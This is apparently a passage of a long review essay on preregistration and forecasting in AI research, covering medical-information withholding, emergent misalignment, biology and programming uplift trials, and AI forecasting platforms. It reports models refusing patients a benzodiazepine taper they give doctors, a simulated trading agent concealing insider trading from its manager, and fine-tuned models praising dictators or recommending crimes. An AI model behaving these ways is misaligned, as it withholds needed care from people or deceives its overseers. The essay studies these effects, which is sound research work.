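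Gringras (2026) registered eight hypotheses for *IatroBench* on OSF, a public registry, about whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left and asks how to taper off it, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a schedule when a psychiatrist asked and refused when the patient asked. Across five models and 22 pairs of scenarios, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors on a 0-to-4 scale of harmful omission.

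The results did not support two of the other hypotheses. Gringras expected models with more safety training to show a larger gap between patients and doctors. The correlation was 0.10, but with only five models it needed to exceed 0.90 to be significant, so the test was very unlikely to support the hypothesis. He also compared how often models took the medical steps that safety training tends to discourage with how often they took other necessary steps. The rates, 72.1% and 69.8%, did not clearly differ.

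The plan is public, and a table in the paper compares each registered test with the one Gringras ran, so readers can judge how much to discount the result. Some of the changes are large. The plan excluded pilot data, but 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot. He had also used pilots to choose scenarios, keeping those that triggered caution in at least four models, so the pilot answers may exaggerate the gap. A second AI judge, which scored the main run, found a smaller gap of 0.22 points, most of it from one model. A planned check of the main scores against doctors' ratings never took place.

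Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, preregistered four of his five experiments on what lies behind deceptive-looking answers. In one of these, a simulated trading system has used inside information and its manager asks about it. Both models leaned further towards hiding the truth when the manager did not already know it, by 33 percentage points in one and 13 in the other. He could not interpret a registered comparison of different payoffs, because the models failed checks on whether they understood the payoffs. The first run of a follow-up experiment also failed its checks, and he reported it as failed.

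The unregistered experiment gave a larger effect. Supplying a misleading cover story raised the models' preference for concealment by 48 and 24 points, compared with supplying only a motive to conceal. Shkolnikov had written down the design beforehand but settled the analysis rules after data collection began. In his list of deviations, he warns readers not to treat the result as preregistered, an easy mistake to make because the results around it were.

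A preregistered analysis can also run into problems when AI models answer too consistently. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a study whose OSF registration specified standard statistical tests that assume a reasonable spread of answers. The models' answers often bunched at the top or bottom of the scale, so the researchers added tests without that assumption. Where no test applied, they used a descriptive fallback from the original plan. Any plan for an AI experiment should include a fallback like this, because copies of one model often all give the same answer, which human participants rarely do.

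### Emergent misalignment and the choice of questions

*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow set of bad examples. Its discoverers measured it on both selected and preregistered questions, which makes it a useful test of whether advance commitment matters. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

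*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, compared with 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

The 20% figure overstates the effect if the team chose the eight questions because they drew striking answers. One critic complained that the team had not explained how it chose the questions. The critic also pointed out that a jailbroken GPT-4o, which goes along with harmful requests, gave misaligned answers to about 5% of the preregistered questions. By that measure, the insecure code made the model hardly worse than jailbreaking would. But the eight questions did not inflate the rate for Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone can download, which gave about 4% to 5% misaligned answers on both sets of questions.

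Other researchers soon got higher rates of misaligned answers by training models on bad medical, financial or sports advice instead of code. The critic replied that this made the result easier to get, since giving bad medical advice is similar to giving bad relationship advice. Defenders answered that suggesting someone murder their husband is very different from recommending the wrong vitamin. A preregistered list of questions cannot settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about what counts as broad generalization.

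By 2026 researchers had tried the experiment on many more open models, with mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers 12 of them. The researchers trained 11 of the models twice, with different random seeds, and found a consistent effect in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three gave inconsistent results and six showed no effect.

The results of individual runs could depend heavily on the random seed, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported a different result in good faith. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed statistical significance with one seed (*p* = 0.051) and easily reached it with the other (*p* < 0.001). Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards misalignment with one seed (*p* = 0.057) and significantly away from it with the other (*p* = 0.038).

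Some newer models seem less susceptible to the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight open models, and the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Qwen3.8-27B shifted by only 0.001 on average, but the researchers suspect that their training method, which adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model, had little effect on it.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on bad advice again. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

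In one set of training runs on the same model, Nadaf found that 27.7% of answers were misaligned, and that the figure fell to zero when he blocked a particular pattern of internal activity throughout training. But insecure code, the original trigger, produced misaligned answers only 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the security-course version, which should have been nearly harmless, produced them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

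Emergent misalignment therefore occurs in some models, but its size depends heavily on the model, the training data and the questions. For insecure code, the preregistered 6% has been a better guide to later results than the 20%, although later researchers used different models and judges. Researchers still use the selected questions. Rao and colleagues measured misalignment on the original eight, which also supplied more than half of the answers behind Nadaf's 27.7%.

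### How common is preregistration?

A handful of registered studies cannot show what share of researchers register. Estimating that share would require a sample chosen without regard to registration, such as every misalignment paper at one conference, and a search of each paper for a dated plan. The estimate would depend on what counted as a plan, because researchers use the word "preregistered" for different things. Betley and colleagues used it for a list of questions, while Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used it for two full plans on the AsPredicted registry.

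Machine learning also has its own version of preregistration, in which researchers hold back part of their data. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) developed their methods on one set of test conditions and wrote down their claims. They then opened a second set and ran the final evaluation once. This protects against tuning a method to the data, but outsiders must trust the researchers' word on when they opened the second set.

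| Study | Where the plan is | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Gringras | OSF | The plan and its date |
| Wu and Shi | AsPredicted | The plans and their dates, through the registration numbers |
| Shkolnikov | The author's public repository | The text of the plans, and less reliably their dates |
| Fukushima | A local file with a timestamp and a hash | That the file is unchanged, if somebody else holds the hash |
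| Blandfort and Pawar | Claims written before opening the held-back data | The code and measurements, but not the order of events |
| Vaid | The author's repository, before its release | Nothing yet |

An auditor who accepted all six would report a much higher rate than one who required a public registry, because only the first two clearly meet that requirement.

Many of the people who preregister their studies work outside the companies that build the leading models. Gringras is a physician, Vaid works at Harvard Business School, and Shkolnikov is an independent researcher. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, reports preregistered simulations of groups of AI agents in up to 16 languages in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026). Some of these researchers may have brought the habit from medicine or psychology. Preregistration would probably be more useful inside the AI companies,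 because outsiders cannot rerun an experiment on a model that its developer has not released.

### Testing one theory against another

Most of these registrations predict that an effect exists, without predicting anything that a rival theory denies. Vaid's main result is an example. A researcher who worries about misalignment might say that training has left the agents with a drive to pass tests, while a less worried one might say that they imitate whatever their surroundings present as normal. If both researchers would have thought the result equally likely, it cannot favour either explanation, however carefully Vaid fixed the plan in advance.

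Language models that read about a whistleblower attribute kinder motives to him than people do. Wu and Shi named two possible explanations in advance. The models might represent malice internally but leave it out of their answers, or they might not represent it at all. To test this, they used a *probe*, a simple formula that detects a concept in a model's internal activity, and compared its reading with the model's rating. In their second plan, they specified which pattern would support each explanation, separately for kind and unkind motives.

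For the unkind motives, the two measures did not reliably differ, so there was no sign that the model was understating them. For duty and concern for others, the stated ratings exceeded the internal readings by 0.49 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright. The first result is weaker because it does not rule out a difference. For self-interest, the range of uncertainty still allowed a rating 0.21 below the internal reading. The final run was also not a very risky test, because a pilot using the same model and different simulated respondents had already given the same numbers to within 0.02.

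Blandfort and Pawar tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, which matters if developers plan to ask them about it. If a model has self-knowledge, its predictions about itself should match its behaviour better than its predictions about AI systems in general do. Across nine evaluations and 12 models, the models' predictions about themselves were no better. When models saw the exact test questions, these predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for their predictions about "capable AI agents in general".

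Emergent misalignment has competing theories too. One is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about the sort of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author everywhere. Another is that training on one subject disturbs parts of the model that also govern other subjects. Nadaf points out that the theories make different predictions about spreading the same amount of bad data across four subjects instead of one. The first predicts more misalignment, because the author now looks bad at everything, and the second predicts a diluted effect. Nadaf found more misalignment, but did not find a mathematical feature of the model that the strongest form of the first theory predicts. All his results come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

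These contests are about how models work, and people who agree on that can still disagree about how dangerous AI will become. In each case the researchers also wrote the predictions for both sides. Nobody who held the losing view had agreed beforehand that the test was fair, so defenders of that view can still say they never made the prediction that failed.

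## Forecasts of a study's result made before the result is known

People find it harder to disown a prediction they made themselves. Some research teams therefore describe an experiment to outsiders who have not seen the data, ask each for a numerical forecast of the result, and publish the forecasts alongside the result. Preregistration commits the researchers to a plan but does not record what anyone else expected, and without that record readers can't tell how surprising the result was.

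Asking people afterwards what they expected works badly, because a result tends to seem obvious once they know it. This may have happened during *Nature*'s review of Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which reported the discovery of emergent misalignment. In the published peer review file, one referee called the jump from insecure code to hatred of people "very surprising". Another at first described the effect as novel and unexpected, but wrote after the team's revisions that "it isn't surprising". Earlier research had found a single internal direction that controls whether a model refuses requests, so this referee thought narrow training could easily switch refusals off everywhere.

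Betley's team replied that the referee was describing a different effect, since their model gave malicious answers to harmless questions but still refused most harmful requests. By then, several follow-up papers had made the team's result familiar. The referee may have changed position because of the earlier research or because the result no longer felt new. A forecast recorded before the referee first read the paper would have helped to show which.

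Social scientists already collect such forecasts on a large scale. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers posted 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform and received 53,298 forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* compares forecasts with results for the 66 projects that had results. The average forecast predicted the actual effect fairly well, but forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the studies found. So forecasters who overestimate the effect of AI in a trial may be making a mistake that people make about most interventions.

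### The survey on emergent misalignment

The team that discovered emergent misalignment surveyed AI researchers, including safety researchers, before releasing the result. Owain Evans, a member of the team, said in *42*, an episode of an AI safety podcast (Filan, 2025), that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". In a later interview with Qureshi, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, he called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

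The team did not tell respondents that its result was surprising. This was sensible, because people who know that a result is surprising can bet against the obvious answer. A team can hide the surprise better by mixing the real question with questions about experiments that had unsurprising results.

Evans gave no figures when he described the survey, so it is hard to say how surprised the respondents should have been. On the logarithmic score, the result carried 1.7 bits of surprise if a typical respondent gave the effect a 30% chance, or 5.6 bits if they gave it 2%. The figures would have been useful in the argument with the *Nature* referee, because the team defended the paper partly by saying that experienced researchers found the result surprising.

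To score forecasts fairly, a survey also has to specify the model, the amount of training data and the rate of bad answers that counts as a yes. *Finding emergent misalignment*, an insider's account of the discovery, reports that the effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, and that the team would probably have missed it with a smaller dataset. A respondent who predicted no broad misalignment would have been roughly right about an experiment with 2,000 examples.

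The survey suggests that researchers did not understand how models generalise from their training. It is much weaker evidence on whether the people most worried about AI are right, because worried and calm researchers may have thought the effect equally unlikely. Checking this would have required recording each respondent's general view of AI risk and comparing the groups' forecasts.

People also disagreed about whether the result was good or bad news. Filan reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is famously pessimistic about AI, was among those who welcomed it. They took it to mean that models learn a general scale from good to evil, so the effects of a little training on good behaviour might spread as widely as the bad behaviour did. Evans found it worrying that models had this tendency and that nobody had noticed, although researchers could presumably have found it earlier. Either interpretation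 would be more convincing if its supporters had said beforehand whether such a result would make them more or less worried.

### The Active Site trial

A 2025 survey about AI and biology asked people how a study's result would change their views. By early that year, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. But nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the practical work, which matters for judging whether AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

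Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a preregistered randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices perform biology tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

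Five people in the internet group succeeded (6.6%), compared with four in the AI group (5.2%). The difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.759).

Active Site had contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and runs forecasting surveys, in August 2025, while the trial was under way. The institute asked 77 people to forecast the success rates before they knew the results. The group comprised 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

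| Group | Forecast for internet only | Forecast for internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The people who knew most about the laboratory work made the worst forecasts, possibly because they underestimated how hard the tasks are for a beginner. But 17 people is a small group, and none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time.

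The trial was also small. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The overall median forecast of 27% was well above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% was also too high. The internet group's median of 12% was within the range.

The trial gives weaker evidence on how much AI multiplies a beginner's chances. The overall median forecasts of 27% and 12% imply a ratio of about 2.3, and the trial's 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial made a gain of 15 percentage points very unlikely, but it could not rule out that AI doubles a small chance of success. Dividing one median by another is crude, but by this measure the virologists were fairly accurate. Their forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3, and Hong's team later estimated 1.4 by pooling all five tasks in the trial. The team chose that analysis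 after seeing the results, and the estimate's range of uncertainty ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI also seems to have helped with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one of these, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A forecaster who expected AI to be useful could fairly cite these results, but the survey's main question was about finishing all three core tasks.

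One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, thinks the trial may have underestimated how much AI can help people who know how to use it. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. Four new leading models also came out while the trial was running. The organiser still considers the result informative, partly because it gave a baseline for what beginners can do without AI. That baseline had been a major point of disagreement, with superforecasters predicting 8% and virologists 30%. The trial's result was close to the superforecasters' figure, and this is probably the dispute it settled most clearly.

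### Did people move as they had said they would?

Active Site also wanted a record of how different results would change forecasters' views of the danger. The institute asked for the probability that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

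Forecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume something else happens. They estimated the risk of an outbreak given different results from a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and was 1.3% if half the participants succeeded.

A forecaster's overall estimate should equal the average of her conditional estimates, weighted by the probability she gives each outcome. As an invented example, suppose she puts the risk at 0.7% if a trial finds a large benefit from AI and 0.2% if it does not, and she gives a large benefit a 20% chance. Her overall estimate should then be 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.3%. If the trial finds no large benefit, she should lower her estimate to 0.2%. A small change can therefore be a consistent response to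 a surprising result. She should lower her estimate by more if she had been confident that AI would help.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters' estimates of what beginners could achieve in a laboratory fell much further, so evidently many of them thought that beginners' skill was only a small part of the danger.

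The group as a whole lowered its forecast of the risk, as its earlier answers implied it should. Most forecasters had expected AI to help more than it did, and they had said that more help would mean more risk. It is harder to check whether they changed their forecasts by the right amount, because the conditional forecasts were about a later trial with newer models, and Parry and colleagues compare group medians instead of comparing the change each person said they would make with the change they made. The 30 people who didn't change their forecasts may have expected the result, thought it irrelevant, or ignored it.

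There is also some reason to doubt that the trial's result was why people changed their estimates. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the results most accurately had the least reason to change their minds, but six of them (40%) lowered their estimates, the same share as in the whole group. Fifteen people are too few to prove much. Respondents also saw one another's forecasts before answering again, which may have influenced them. The range of opinion narrowed considerably in the second survey, perhaps partly because people moved towards the group's view. The institute could have separated the two influences by showing the trial's results to everyone and the other forecasts to only half.

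An earlier survey gives another reason for caution about conditional forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025. Based on the conditional forecast, estimates later that year should have been nearer to 1.5%, but the median in the Active Site survey, before anyone knew the trial's results, was still 0.3%.

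The two surveys had different respondents and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so this doesn't show that any individual broke their word. The later respondents may also have had good reasons to consider the written test less important than the earlier respondents did. But the comparison suggests that an imagined milestone can seem more alarming than a real one. Asking the same people again after the milestone would test this much better.

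In the second Active Site survey, the median forecaster expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if they repeated it in 2030. A much higher success rate in a repeat would show that the forecasters had relied too much on the results of a trial of mid-2025 models.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR found a similar gap between forecasts and results in its own 2025 trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools, so that they could compare how long similar work took with and without AI.

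Economists forecast that AI would cut the programmers' time by 39%, machine learning experts forecast 38%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 39% longer.

The programmers did not notice the slowdown, and estimated after the trial that AI had saved them 20% of their time. If METR had relied on interviews alone, it would have concluded that their forecast was nearly right. Participants' impressions were more accurate in the Active Site trial, where the AI group was less convinced in the eighth week than in the second that the models had helped.

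All the median forecasts in the two trials were too optimistic about AI, which fits the general tendency to overestimate effects that *Forecasting Social Science* found. But forecasters don't always expect too much of AI. They expected it to match top virologists on a written test years later than it did, and researchers did not expect emergent misalignment at all. A more likely explanation for the trial forecasts is that people overestimate how quickly a model's abilities turn into useful results for the person using it.

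The programmer result also went out of date quickly. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range of 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. METR considered the new figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

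The experts who forecast time savings of nearly 40% were wrong about the tools of early 2025. Their forecasts might have been closer for later tools, but the experts can't claim credit for that, because they were forecasting one trial with one generation of tools. A forecaster who expects AI to save programmers a lot of time soon can make a better record by giving a separate number for each year.

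### Forecasts of other misalignment results

Outsiders seem to rarely forecast the results of misalignment experiments. In the preregistered experiments on cheating, deception and self-knowledge described earlier, the researchers made the predictions themselves. Forecasts by outsiders are hard to count exactly, because a team can run a small survey and never publish the answers.

A forecasting survey needs only a clear description of the experiment and a few dozen willing people, so cost probably isn't the main obstacle. The Active Site trial, by comparison, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to the organiser's post for METR. Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle, since researchers have to reveal an unpublished idea to people who might be working on something similar. Many striking results also turn up by accident, so there is no plan to show anyone beforehand.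 But the team can still survey outsiders before announcing the result, as the discoverers of emergent misalignment did.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues call for a science of alignment that can predict when training will cause misbehaviour. Some researchers now use AI to make such predictions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) gives instructions for scoring a set of training data from 0 to 100 on four features that earlier research linked to emergent misalignment. Two of these are whether the data teach the model a coherent bad character rather than isolated mistakes, and whether the bad behaviour looks competent and intentional.

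Researchers drew up these features after the first experiments, so a score would be a real prediction only if it were for a new dataset and fixed before anyone trained a model on that data. Having human forecasters score the same data would show whether the AI's forecasts are better than theirs. The AI forecaster may also have hindsight, because its training data may include papers that report the results. The fairest test would use experiments that nobody had run when its training ended.

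## Forecasting platforms, tournaments and expert surveys

Forecasting platforms keep questions about AI open for years, whereas a survey about one experiment ends when the result comes in. The platforms also store the forecasts, so anyone can look up what a crowd believed on a particular day.

### How a dated question works

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, users propose questions and moderators edit and approve them. Each question has *resolution criteria*, the written rules for determining its answer. Forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or spread their probability over a range of dates or numbers. The site combines the forecasts into a community prediction, a median weighted toward recent forecasts, and plots it over time. Staff eventually resolve the question, and forecasters earn points for accuracy and occasionally prize money.

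Manifold uses play money. Anyone can open a market, and the person who opens it normally writes the rules and decides the outcome. Traders buy shares in "yes" or "no", and each share in the correct answer pays one unit. If "yes" shares cost 0.20, a trader who thinks the probability of "yes" is 50% should buy some, which pushes the price up. The price is therefore a running estimate of that probability.

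Real-money markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi work in much the same way, with shares that pay a dollar if the prediction is right. Traders have more reason to research their answers, but only when the payoff is near. Someone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay about 5.5 cents today for a guaranteed dollar in 2100, so the price of a share in a very distant event is a poor guide to the event's probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also criticizes prediction markets for covering few questions and says that people game the resolution criteria.

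Some markets have very few traders. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* had 23, so one persistent trader with enough play money could probably have moved its estimate by years. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which supplies the date for a clock on the site's AI page, has attracted more than 1,000 traders.

How a market resolves also depends on who judges it. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and the traders had to discuss how to settle the market. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required "industry experts" to agree that it had happened, and one trader rejected that rule on the grounds that such experts are biased. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* at least names its judges. It covers the event that Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on, and it resolves to yes if either man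 acknowledges that an AI has succeeded.

### How wording shaped one forecast

The question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has been open on Metaculus since January 2020. To count, a single AI system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the level of the silver medal in a contest called the Loebner Prize
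- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of language puzzles
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The question's original title called this the first "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and people quoted the forecast that way. For example, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a post on Astral Codex Ten, gave the forecast as the date of the "first AGI", though it noted that the four tasks were easier than fully matching human intelligence.

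| Date of the forecast | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 |
| Mid-2025 | 7 February 2027 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| March 2026 | 11 April 2028 |

In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 20 November 2025. By March 2026, when the question was still open and had about 1,700 forecasters, the estimated arrival date had moved 14 months later, even though AI had kept improving. Part of this shift is automatic, because each month that passes without the system arriving rules out some early dates.

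The Atari game probably explains much of the rest. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, wrote in February 2026 that AI had reportedly met the other three criteria. The remaining forecast was largely about whether anyone would make the effort to get a general-purpose system through the 1980s game under these restrictions.

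Even the three successes are open to dispute. Mollick credited them to three different models, but the rules require a single system. The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous". Staff will therefore have to judge what would have won the medal.

Other definitions give very different dates. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave 2027 for "weakly general" AI and June 2033 for a "general" system, which also needs robotic skills and has to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required a commercial system to beat the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times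 the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and 2050 as the likely date if they did. Different people answered these questions, so definitions don't explain the whole gap.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether experts and superforecasters could reach agreement about the greatest dangers to humanity through debate. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. The institute paid bonuses for persuading others.

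The participants forecast the chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post, reports that superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and experts gave about 3%.

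Disagreement about whether AGI was coming explains only part of this gap. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median rose to only 1%. Most of them apparently expected people to survive AGI even if it came by then.

Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of embarrassment. In support, it notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

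Several participants blamed the format instead. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users. A commenter there put the dropout rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Many superforecasters he debated suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

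The experts were also unusual in that about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' estimates, 3% and 0.38%, therefore partly reflects who agreed to spend months discussing extinction risk.

### Forecasts that nobody can collect on

A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if extinction doesn't happen, so a forecaster who cares only about the reward should always call it unlikely. The institute tried to get around this by rewarding other things, including accurate near-term forecasts, persuasive arguments and correct predictions of other participants' answers. Rewarding those predictions can encourage careful thought, but it rewards knowing what other participants think, even if they are wrong.

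Humanity's survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about whether a 0.38% or a 3% forecast of extinction by AI was better. A superforecaster who gave 0.38% would have assigned 99.62% to the outcome, and an expert who gave 3% would have assigned 97%. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, or about 0.04 bits in the superforecaster's favour.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the answer format. In a related survey of the public, people gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute wrote in the same discussion that the size of the effect surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but nobody had tested that.

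### Scoring the near-term questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare the groups. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that came true. The last column is the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
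|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average probability** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or six bits of evidence. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and each alone is worth only one to two bits.

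The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. They had expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Expecting fast technological change made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

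Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and each risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

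In this tournament, participants with better forecasting records did not give lower estimates. This weakens the common argument that superforecasters' track record is a reason to trust their 0.38%. It also weakens the opposing argument, based on AI having improved faster than superforecasters expected, because the more worried participants were not better forecasters overall.

Accuracy and views on risk may still be related. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of anyone's skill, and many of them had nothing to do with AI. The participants most and least worried about AI also gave similar answers to the shorter-term questions, so the results could reveal little about which group was more accurate. A follow-up study with 22 forecasters who disagreed about AI looked for questions on which their answers would differ more.

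The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, and both groups knew in advance that the outcome would depend on his judgement. If he does affirm it, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits; otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.12 bits.

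### The AI Digest surveys

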